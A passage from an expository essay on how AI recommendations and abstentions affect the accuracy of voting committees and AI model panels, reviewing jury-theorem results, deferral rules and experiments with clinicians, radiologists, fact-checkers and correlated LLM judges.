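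Discussion might protect a committee from an AI's mistakes in the same way, by showing members how many of their colleagues have contrary evidence. But these groups had no expert. If members heard an AI's recommendation first, some might repeat it instead of reporting their own evidence, and overreaction would make a late recommendation more dangerous. It is safer for members to write down what they know before they hear the recommendation.

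*The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks* (2019), by Berno Buechel and Lydia Mechtenberg, studies voters who can privately recommend an option to their contacts. It finds, in theory and in the laboratory, that such advice can make a majority less accurate even when all voters share a common interest. The risk arises when some voters have much larger audiences than others. Their contacts should then ignore the recommendations, but following them can still be an equilibrium. An AI that most of a committee consults has a similarly large audience.

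### When agreement is a warning

In the Edinburgh and Columbia experiments, the public signal's errors were independent of the members' errors. If an AI instead shares some of the members' errors, its agreement with them is weaker evidence than it seems. In extreme cases, agreement can be evidence that everyone is wrong.

Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, tested whether people can recognise such a case. They give the example of fake customer reviews, because of which a product with only praise may be worse than one with a few complaints. Their preregistered plan, *Too Good to be True* (2020), describes a choice between a red and a blue state, with three signals that are each normally right 60% of the time. In one version, if the state is red, there is a 50% chance that all three signals will be blue.

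Two blue signals and one red then make blue 75% likely. But three blue signals have a probability of 0.6³, or 21.6%, if the state is blue, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4³, or 53.2%, if it is red. Blue is then only 29% likely, so the third blue signal should change a voter's mind. A voter who ignores the correlation will instead become more confident in blue.

In an experiment by Fehrler and colleagues, some participants saw all three signals and decided alone. Others were in groups of three, where each member saw one signal and could report it before a majority vote. People performed poorly overall, and individuals and groups differed only slightly in accuracy, so voting together gave little protection against misleading evidence.

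The possibility of correlation did help in one way, by making members of mixed groups more honest, as theory predicted. In these groups, two members earned more for being right when the state was blue. This gave the third member a reason to hide her signal when signals were independent, but if they could be correlated, a false report might conceal the pattern that showed the evidence was misleading.

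*Correlation neglect in voting decisions* (Moser and Wallmeier, 2021) found signs of a similar error in an online experiment. Participants voted on whether their group would receive a fixed payment or a lottery with the same expected value, after seeing signals about which option might bring a bonus or a penalty. The results suggest that some participants switched their votes because they overlooked the correlation between signals.

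If people make this mistake with an AI, they will treat its agreement as new evidence when it may only repeat a source they have already used. An AI could reduce this risk by naming the sources it relied on. If it has nothing to add to the evidence the members already share, its recommendation can only make them more confident.

### From a coloured signal to an AI adviser

None of these experiments used an AI, and people might follow an AI's advice more or less often than participants followed the experts. The Edinburgh members knew exactly how accurate the expert was, whereas people consulting an AI usually have to guess. In the dot experiment by Mooers and colleagues, participants overestimated the accuracy of human experts. If people also overestimate an AI's accuracy, it could gain more influence than its record justifies. But people may also distrust an AI whose advice they would follow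 if it came from a human. Only experiments that tell participants the adviser is an AI can measure this effect.

The Edinburgh expert also gave no reasons. An AI can explain that it prefers a supplier because of a particular pump test, and a member who knows the test was flawed can then discount the advice. But members who cannot check the explanation may find a fluent argument more persuasive than a coloured box on a screen.

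Kawamura and Vlaseros also chose an expert who was only slightly more accurate than each member and much less accurate than a good majority, so we cannot infer from their results how often real AI advisers fall in that range.

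## Experiments that show or hide an AI's recommendation

Engineers, unlike voting theorists, typically study a case with one AI, one decision and one person who takes over if the AI does not answer. They usually assumed that this person would decide as well as they would have without an AI. Several experiments have since tested that assumption by showing people the AI's opinion on some cases and hiding it on others.

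### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied programs that could refuse to classify an input. Under Chow's rule, a program answers only if the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of passing the case on. Suppose the AI's answer to a particular case is right with probability *m*, and the person who would take over is right with probability *h*. If a mistake costs *L* and the person's time costs *c*, the AI should answer when

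L(1 − m) < L(1 − h) + c, which is the same as m > h − c/L.

For example, a hospital might assign a loss of 100 to a misread scan and 5 to the use of a radiologist's time. If the radiologist is right 90% of the time, passing a scan on has an expected loss of 100 × 0.10 + 5 = 15, so the AI should answer only when it is more than 85% sure. If it is 80% sure, answering has an expected loss of 20, and it should pass the scan on. On a busy night, when the loss for using the radiologist's time rises to 20, the threshold falls to 70% and the AI should read the same scan itself.

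*Selective prediction* systems answer some cases and withhold an answer on the rest. The simplest ones withhold whenever their confidence is low. This helps little if people struggle with the same cases, so *learning to defer* also uses records of people's decisions to find the cases that people handle better than the system does. Both methods need good calibration.

The formula treats a person's accuracy, *h*, as fixed, but it may depend on what the AI shows them. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the system choose both when to ask a person and what that person sees. In the hospital example, if seeing the AI's weak guess lowered the radiologist's accuracy from 90% to 84%, the AI's threshold would fall from 85% to 79%.

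### How Chow's rule differs from voting theory

Chow's rule compares the AI with whoever would decide in its place. A voter doesn't replace anyone, so she has to consider when her ballot would change the result.

The two approaches can give opposite answers. The hospital committee's majority is right 80.0% of the time, so Chow's rule would exclude an AI that is right 70% of the time from the decision. But adding that AI as an eighth voter would raise the committee's accuracy to 81.0%, because the AI is more accurate than any single member.

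Chow's rule can also make an AI give recommendations too often. An AI that is right 70% of the time is more accurate than each member who consults it privately, so the rule has it answer everyone, even when so many copy it that the group's decisions get worse. The rule doesn't account for what other poorly informed voters will do. It suits an AI that either makes the whole decision or hands it over entirely.

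### Telling people that the AI deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested the fixed-fallback assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a photo contained an animal, which is hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged. Their AI passed about 1% of the photos on to people. It was right on 97.8% of the photos it kept and 57.7% of those it passed on, so its confidence was a good guide to which photos it was likely to get wrong.

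The researchers then showed 198 people 80 of the difficult photos each. Some photos came with the AI's guess, some with a message that the AI had deferred, some with both and some with neither. The AI was right about half of these photos. The table shows how often people were right. The figures for photos with a visible guess are approximate because they are calculated from published averages.

| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
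|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues suspect that this message made people concentrate harder because it marked the photo as difficult, though the researchers did not measure effort.

Seeing the AI's guess hurt people's accuracy because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same photos. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so its guess raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, people were close to chance and easier to sway, and their accuracy fell by 8.7 points. The net harm depends on how often the AI is right. At its actual rate of 57.7% on such photos, gains and losses of this size would leave a net loss of less than one point.

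### Clinicians who misread the AI's silence

Announcing a deferral worked less well in a medical study. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. An AI gave a score for each condition.

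Every clinician handled three cases without the AI and then six with it. In those six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's scores. The other 134 saw only some scores, with a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the rest. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and about 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. A real system would not have the true diagnoses, so this was a very favourable test of hiding scores. The table covers only conditions whose AI scores were marked for hiding.

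| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Overall accuracy was still seven points lower than without the AI. That gap was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

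Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the AI's deferral on a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though all the clinicians in that group had first confirmed that a deferral did not mean this. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. The Serengeti AI showed its whole recommendation or none of it, whereas this one gave scores for some conditions and not others, which makes a missing score easier to misread.

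Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may therefore help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline, but not the difference between the two groups that used the AI.

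A hospital that set Chow's threshold from the clinicians' accuracy without AI would assume that *h* was 62%, when it was closer to 55%, so it would pass too many cases to the clinicians.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared chest X-ray readings by AI alone, by a radiologist alone, and by a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. In total, 227 radiologists read X-rays of 324 patients. They sometimes saw the AI's probability for each condition, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

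The radiologists made the right decision 70.4% of the time. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. The predictions improved their decisions when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was unsure. Seeing the clinical history did improve their performance, so the radiologists had useful evidence that the AI lacked.

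Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and they treated it as independent of their own evidence although both came partly from the same X-ray. Only the second mistake, double counting, can make advice harmful, because someone who just gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. If a radiologist has already taken a faint shadow into account, an AI that reacts to the same shadow adds little, but the radiologist may treat its prediction as a second piece of evidence. When the AI's predicted probability of a condition was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates after seeing it, although they should have lowered them.

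*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies the same mistake in theory. In its model, whether advice helps or harms depends on the AI's ability and on how much its knowledge overlaps with the person's.

Because of these mistakes, the best policy in the radiology experiment sends most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. If radiologists combined the two kinds of evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance. In a later editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the physician Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles between radiologists and AI.

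A hospital might prefer to show predictions only to the radiologists who benefit, but researchers disagree about whether it can identify them. In a 2024 reanalysis of the experiment, Yu and colleagues could not predict the effect of AI assistance from radiologists' characteristics or their performance without it. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) finds that ability and calibration do help determine who gains.

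### Fact-checkers who lose little either way

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, turned the choice between automation and human judgment into a threshold rule and tested it on fact-checking. Their AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave a calibrated probability *x* that a statement was true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the accuracy of people who see *x* and then decide for themselves. The AI should make the decision if

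max{x, 1 − x} > V(x).

This is Chow's rule with no penalty for using the person's time, except that V(x) comes from people who have seen the AI's opinion. To measure it, the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they should decide. When it was 81%, people were right 79% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 81%, so the AI should decide. The best policy was to give people the statements with probabilities between 33% and 69%. A rational person who sees *x* could copy the AI, so automation helps here only because people make mistakes.

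In a second stage, about 2,000 other people tried five policies, judging 40 statements each.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people otherwise | No AI probability | 74.7% |
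| AI decides when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. On the statements that the AI passed on, it made almost no difference whether people saw its probability. The gap of 0.2 points was not statistically significant. (People who did not see the probability still knew that 57% of the statements they received were true.)

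Hiding an unsure opinion helped in the Serengeti experiment but not here. One likely reason is that the fact-checkers and the AI had different evidence. The fact-checkers could search the web, unlike GPT-4o, and the two sets of assessments were only weakly correlated once the truth of the statement was taken into account. The fact-checkers also saw the AI's confidence, so someone who saw 52% could tell that the AI was almost guessing, while the Serengeti participants saw only "animal" or "no animal".

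Unlike the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the AI roughly the right weight but trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI would add only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse.

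With a better AI, the best policy would pass fewer statements to people. The researchers used their measurements of V(x) to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. The best policy would still pass 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probabilities, they would be right 83.0% of the time.

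### How far a recommendation moves one person

These studies mostly compare final decisions, but *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) recorded people's beliefs immediately before and after each recommendation. Its 377 participants looked at 160 photos of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. After each estimate, an AI displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

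In 98.1% of the pairs, the second estimate either moved towards the AI's recommendation or stayed the same. Because this figure includes unchanged estimates, it doesn't show how often people moved towards the AI. The average movement towards the AI was only 7 percentage points. Participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, but the AI was right 76.3% of the time, so always copying it would have improved their accuracy by more than three times as much.

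People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident belief. Among those who had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% after the AI recommended "over". An estimate of 31.8% still favours "under", so the average person in this group would not change their vote. People who leaned only slightly against the AI moved by about 8 points, which is enough to move someone from 45% to 53% and so change their vote. In a vote between two options, advice like this would probably change mainly the votes of people who were already unsure.

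Half of the participants also read that the AI was right about 76% of the time and better than most people, and they saw its accuracy for each age group in every round. Participants with and without this information revised their beliefs in much the same way and ended up about equally accurate. Afterwards, those who had received the information estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and the others estimated it at 67%.

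The Edinburgh committees reacted much more strongly to stated accuracy, perhaps because their members also knew exactly how accurate their own signals were. Kovach and colleagues' participants were given no such information about their own judgment. If an AI states only its own accuracy, people may not be able to tell whether to trust it more than themselves.

### Advice before or after a person's own judgment

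An AI can give its recommendation at the start or wait until people have made a first judgment. Karge, Ferguson and colleagues call these arrangements AI-first and AI-follow in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*. The usual argument for waiting is that an early recommendation anchors people, so they never form an independent view.

There is little evidence that waiting to show the AI's recommendation helps. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed patients first without AI assistance and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that order affected the quality of diagnoses, although radiologists became faster with practice. All participants in the face experiment gave their own estimate first, and they made too little use of the AI. The experiment had no group that saw the AI first, so we can't tell whether the order was the reason. In Invernizzi's committees,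 a strong public signal even had more influence when members saw it last.

Asking for a person's judgment first would also let a program combine it with the AI's. In the fact-checking study, the best statistical combination of the AI's probabilities and people's reported ones was right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the 74.9% from dividing the statements between people and the AI. A committee's first vote is more useful than one person's first judgment, because its margin shows which decisions to leave to the AI.

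### When a group votes after hearing the AI

In all of these AI experiments, people made decisions alone, so the results show how advice affects each person's accuracy. A group's accuracy can move in the opposite direction.

Karge and colleagues apply the model of voters who copy an opinion leader to a group that votes after hearing an AI. Each member copies the AI with probability π and otherwise keeps her own view. Let Δ be the average probability that a member privately favours the right answer, minus the average probability that she favours a particular wrong one. Karge and colleagues prove that a large group will almost certainly choose correctly, even when the AI is wrong, if

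(1 − π)Δ − π > 0

for every wrong answer. The members who ignore the AI must favour the right answer strongly enough to outvote those who copy its mistake. With two options and members who are right 61.8% of the time, like the participants in the face experiment before they saw advice, Δ is 0.618 − 0.382 = 0.236. The condition then holds only if members copy the AI less than about 19% of the time.

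The participants in the face experiment improved as much as they would have if they had copied the AI 30% of the time. We can use that figure to estimate how the same advice would affect groups.

| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Seven voters | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Fifteen voters | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| Very large group | close to 100% | 76.3% |

People who give an AI too little weight to maximize their own accuracy can still give it too much weight for a large group to be most accurate. The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. This is too optimistic for photos of faces, because someone who looks older than they are will mislead many voters at once. Real groups would therefore be less accurate without advice than the table suggests, so advice might reduce their accuracy by less.

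None of these experiments tested whether committee members follow an AI as readily as the Edinburgh members followed a coloured signal, or whether they allow for their colleagues having heard the same advice. The effect of an AI's silence on a vote is also unknown. If every committee member sees that an AI has declined to comment on a diagnosis, and they misread this, as some of the clinicians may have done, the silence acts as a misleading public signal. A direct test would give committees the same cases under three conditions (the AI's opinion is shown, a message says that the AI defers, or no AI is mentioned) and compare how often the majority is right.

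## Panels of AI models that may abstain: theorems, simulations and measurements

When the voters are AI models, a developer can choose the rule for when each one votes or abstains and test it on thousands of questions with known answers. Many AI systems already use voting. In a method called *self-consistency*, a program asks one model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. In a *judge panel*, several models vote on whether another model's answer is good. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, trace both methods to the jury theorem. Developers can also use the votes as a rough measure of confidence and have the system withhold its answer when the panel is too divided.

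Repeated samples from one model meet the theorem's independence condition in a narrow sense, because each sample on a given question is a fresh draw with the same chance of being right. But that chance varies between questions, and where it is below one half, more samples make a wrong majority more likely. Sasahara and colleagues compare two cases in which a model's average accuracy is 70%. If its accuracy is 70% on every question, a majority of 14 samples is right 93.8% of the time. If its accuracy is 51% on half of the questions and 89% on the other half, the majority is right only 76.5% of the time.

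### Grading that rewards guessing

A model may never abstain if its training has taught it to guess. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) starts from this argument, which Adam Kalai and colleagues made in an OpenAI study, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* > 0 of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, more than the zero points for admitting ignorance.

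Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a confidence target and give credit for admitting uncertainty. One way to enforce a target *t* is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 75%, the penalty is three points.

A fixed target suits a model that answers alone, but on a panel the right target depends on the other voters. In the hospital committee, it is 65% for an AI with the eighth vote and 50% for one that fills in for a sick member. A model trained to meet the 50% target would vote too often as the eighth voter, and one trained to meet the 65% target would vote too seldom as a substitute.

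Any such target also needs good calibration. Karge cites research suggesting that models' assessments of their own competence correlate with how often they are right. But Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, conclude from earlier work that models generally judge their own ability poorly unless developers tune them for it. Both can be true of a model that is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and 60% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Such a model ranks its answers correctly but would still vote on many questions where it should abstain. A developer can correct this by setting the cutoff from the model's measured accuracy at each level of stated confidence.

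### Learning from a practice record

In Karge's model, each AI has a fixed accuracy that it does not know. It answers a series of two-option practice questions, learns after each one whether it was right, and then decides whether to vote on a final question. The model does not use stated confidence.

The AI's belief about its accuracy is a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. If every accuracy seems equally likely at first, both numbers start at 1. Each right answer adds 1 to the first number and each wrong answer adds 1 to the second. After three right answers and two wrong ones, the belief is Beta(4, 3).

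The AI's confidence is the probability, under this belief, that its accuracy is above a critical level. For Beta(4, 3) and a critical level of one half, that probability is 42/64, or about 65%. The AI votes if its confidence is above a second number, the *gate*, so it would vote with a gate of 50% and abstain with a gate of 75%. The 65% is the AI's confidence that it is better than chance, while its best estimate of its accuracy is lower, at 4/7, or 57%.

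Karge's Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the probability that the majority is right. Let pᵢ be the accuracy of AI *i*, let vᵢ be the probability that it passes the gate, and let *T* be the number of rounds, including the final vote. The probability is at least

1 − exp(−M² / 2S), where M = Σ (2pᵢ − 1)vᵢ and S = Σ [(T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4].

*M* is the correct option's expected lead in votes, and must be positive for the bound to apply. *S* limits how far luck in the practice rounds and the final vote could move that lead. A large expected lead that luck can change only slightly therefore guarantees a high success rate. Karge also proves that the success rate approaches 100% as the panel grows, if average accuracy stays above one half by some margin and the gate always gives competent AIs a reasonable chance of voting.

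Karge then simulated panels that answered 19 practice questions before one final vote, repeating each simulation 2,000 times. In the main panel, half of the AIs were right 75% of the time and the other half 35%, for an average of 55%. With a gate of 50%, an AI votes if it got at least ten practice questions right. The stronger AIs pass the gate 99% of the time and the weaker ones 9%.

The gate helped in these simulations. We can calculate from Karge's settings that a panel of 50 is right about 99% of the time with the gate, compared with about 73% if everyone votes (counting ties as failures). The theorem guarantees only a 17% chance of being right for the same panel, because it allows for much worse luck than usually occurs. Very strict gates did harm, because even the stronger AIs could rarely pass them in 19 questions.

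The gate also worked when the AIs began with a wrong estimate of their own accuracy. In one of Karge's examples, an AI that is right 75% of the time starts with the estimate Beta(2, 6), as if it had got most questions wrong. After 19 practice questions, it would still vote 92% of the time.

### The weak voters a gate lets through

Most of the gain in these simulations comes from removing voters who are worse than chance. A critical level of one half does not remove the voters that the swing voter's curse is about, who are better than chance but less accurate than the others. With enough practice, an AI that is right 55% of the time becomes almost certain that it is better than a coin toss, so it votes. As the eighth voter on the hospital committee, it would make the group less accurate. Calibrated agents who attend only to their own precision may therefore fail to improve the group, although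 Karge suggests that they naturally do.

The model allows a higher critical level, so the developer could ask each AI whether its accuracy is above 65%. Nineteen practice questions are too few to determine this. With a gate of 50%, an AI would need at least 13 right answers to vote. An AI with 55% accuracy would get that many 17% of the time, and one with 65% accuracy only 48% of the time. Distinguishing 55% from 65% accuracy with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 260 questions.

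Abstention can also waste evidence from voters who are reliably wrong. On a question with two options, the opposite of a vote that is right 35% of the time is right 65% of the time. If the developer reversed the weaker AIs' votes in Karge's panel of 50, the majority would be right about 99.8% of the time. The ideal voting weights would also reverse these votes, since they are negative for voters who are right less than half the time.

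Karge's gate applies to each AI as a whole, not to individual questions, so an AI that passes may vote on questions that are unusually hard for it, and one that fails may abstain on questions it would have answered well. A system that withholds answers question by question needs evidence about each question, most commonly how far the panel agrees.

### Why large panels look divided

A natural rule is to stay silent whenever the panel is divided. But even a panel of excellent, independent advisers will often be divided if it is large enough, because each member makes occasional mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call a panel visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side. For *K* advisers who are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a visible split is

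1 − q^(K − 1) · (Kp + q) − p^(K − 1) · (Kq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink towards zero as the panel grows. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel is visibly split on 61% of questions.

Visible splits and correct majorities both become nearly certain in large panels, but at different speeds. If K advisers are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance that the panel is nearly unanimous shrinks roughly like p^K, and the chance that its majority is wrong shrinks roughly like (4pq)^(K/2). These rates are equal when p² = 4pq, which gives p = 80%. If advisers are right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below 80%, splits eventually become more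 likely. This first happens with 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time, with 14 if each is right 70%, and with 32 if each is right 75%.

Adding advisers beyond those sizes still makes the majority more accurate. When a panel splits, the majority is usually still right. Suppose 14 advisers with 70% accuracy divide eight to six. Six votes on each side cancel, leaving two for the majority, so the odds that it is right are (0.7/0.3)² to 1, a probability of about 84.5%. That is lower than the panel's overall accuracy of 93.8% but much higher than a single adviser's 70%.

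In this example, a panel that abstained whenever it was visibly split would withhold 95% of its answers, and 93% of those would have been right. A better rule is to answer whenever the vote is nine to five or wider. The panel then answers 79% of questions and is right on about 99% of those.

When advisers are independent and equally accurate, the strength of the evidence from their votes depends only on the margin between the two sides. A vote of 51 to 49 is as strong as a vote of 2 to 0, so a rule that requires a fixed share of the panel to agree becomes needlessly strict as the panel grows. Sasahara and colleagues suggest that systems tell users how much disagreement to expect and keep a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk.

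These results change if advisers share errors. Sasahara and colleagues also simulated 14 advisers with 70% accuracy and correlated errors. With a moderately strong correlation (0.5 on their model's scale), the panel was visibly split on only 63% of questions, instead of 95%. All 14 advisers were wrong together about once in 66 questions, compared with once in 20 million if they were independent. Advisers with correlated errors therefore agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

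### Nine models with about two independent votes

Real models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The main task was to read two sentences and say whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 questions, the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

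Kohli measured how strongly each pair of models tended to be wrong on the same questions. The average correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A formula from survey statistics turns the average correlation *r* into a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent voters who would provide about as much information as *k* correlated ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

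The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, and on three other sets of questions the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. However, a developer would need questions with known answers to pick the best model in advance.

Because of this correlation, an extra vote adds very little. Panels of five models had 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding the other four models raised this by only 0.22. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide no more than about 2.6 effective votes.

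One abstention therefore does little harm to a panel's accuracy and may improve it. When Kohli removed one model at a time, accuracy rose in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the largest loss was half a point. The other gains were below one point, so some may be due to chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 67.6% of the time, about average for the panel. But its errors were closely correlated with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, so one shared mistake often received three votes. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was slightly less accurate, yet the panel did marginally worse without it, because its errors overlapped less with the others'. A model may thus have a good reason to abstain that its own practice record could never reveal, so the developer needs a record of which models fail together.

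Choosing models from different companies did not prevent correlated errors. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting votes by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points, because the usual weights assume independent errors and the models were about equally accurate.

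Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions. Of the 51 questions that all nine models missed, 36 were in the third of the sample on which the human annotators disagreed most. But Kohli found a similar correlation, 0.44, on a task where models chose the better of two responses and the correct choice was fixed in advance. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

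### Answering only above a vote threshold

A system can still use agreement to decide when to answer, as long as it measures how well agreement predicts correctness. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues studied panels of many samples from one model. A panel answers only if at least *k* of its *n* samples agree. Its *accuracy* is the share of all questions it answers correctly, its *yield* is the share it answers at all, and its *trust* is the share of its answers that are correct, which equals accuracy divided by yield.

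Raising the threshold provably never increases accuracy or yield. A stricter panel gives a subset of the answers that a more lenient one would give, so it can lose correct answers but never gain any. Any benefit must come from losing wrong answers faster than correct ones.

Whether this happens depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues distinguish *bewilderment*, the chance that a sample is one of many scattered wrong answers, from *deceptiveness*, the chance that a sample is the most tempting wrong answer, given that it is not a scattered one. Their example of a deceptive question is how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry". Scattered mistakes rarely gather enough votes to win, but deceptive ones do.

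Suppose a model answers a question correctly 42% of the time, gives one tempting wrong answer 18% of the time and scatters its other answers. A large panel of samples from this model will almost always choose correctly, because the right answer is the most common. On a second question, which has only two possible answers, the model is right 40% of the time. A large panel will almost always be wrong, and requiring a threshold of agreement before it answers makes its answers less trustworthy. If five samples agree on this question, they are wrong 88% of the time.

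In tests with Meta's Llama 3 models, higher thresholds raised trust considerably. The first three rows of the table come from 500 reports on heart patients, and the last two from arithmetic problems that the model had to solve without showing its work.

| Question | Trust with a lenient threshold | Trust with a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How much blood the heart pumps per beat | about 94% | 98% |
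| Severity of a narrowed mitral valve | 85–89% | 94% |
| Severity of a leaking mitral valve | 70–74% | 93% |
| Multiplication | 61% | 88% |
| Sums with several operations | 48% | 65% |

The theorem of Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues shows that the loss of answers was substantial on the harder tasks, although they describe it as relatively modest. For the leaking valve, the panel answered at most 74% of all questions correctly. If 93% of its answers were right at the strict threshold, it answered at most 74/93 of the questions, or about 80%. By the same reasoning, it left at least 30% of the multiplication problems unanswered.

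For a panel of nine different models, Kohli reports how many questions produced each level of disagreement and how often the majority was right at that level. From these figures we can calculate how often the panel would answer, and how often it would be right, if it answered only when enough models agreed.

| Models that must agree | Questions answered | Answers that are right | Majority's accuracy on the unanswered questions |
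|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 72% | – |
| At least six | 83% | 77% | 47% |
| At least seven | 66% | 81% | 54% |
| At least eight | 50% | 87% | 58% |
| All nine | 32% | 91% | 63% |

The last column shows the accuracy that people or another system must beat on the questions the panel leaves unanswered. If the panel requires eight votes, it abstains on half of the questions, and the final decisions become more accurate only if people or another system get more than 58% of those questions right. If they do worse, the panel is more accurate on the questions it answers, but the final decisions are less accurate overall. As with the clinicians who saw an AI defer, the developer would have to measure their accuracy after the panel has abstained.

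The table also shows why a developer should not infer confidence from the number of votes alone. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, but would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. When eight models agreed and one did not, the majority was right 78.7% of the time instead of the predicted 99.9%. With three options to choose from, five-to-four majorities were right only 46.6% of the time. A threshold based on the jury theorem would therefore let through far more mistakes than the developer expected. Basing the threshold on measured results would avoid this problem.

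### Language models that reason about other votes

With all of these rules, the developer decides in advance when a model should abstain. An AI that joined an unfamiliar group would have to decide for itself, by inferring what the other votes imply about the state. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill with groups of 40 AI voters, but none of them could abstain.

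The voters decided whether to hire a job candidate who was equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. Five always wanted to hire, three never did, and the other 32 wanted to hire only a qualified candidate. Each voter had a good or bad impression of the candidate. In the harder version, a qualified candidate made a good impression 80% of the time and an unqualified one 60% of the time. If the 32 voters follow their impressions, an unqualified candidate gets about 24 of the 40 votes, and the group hires her.

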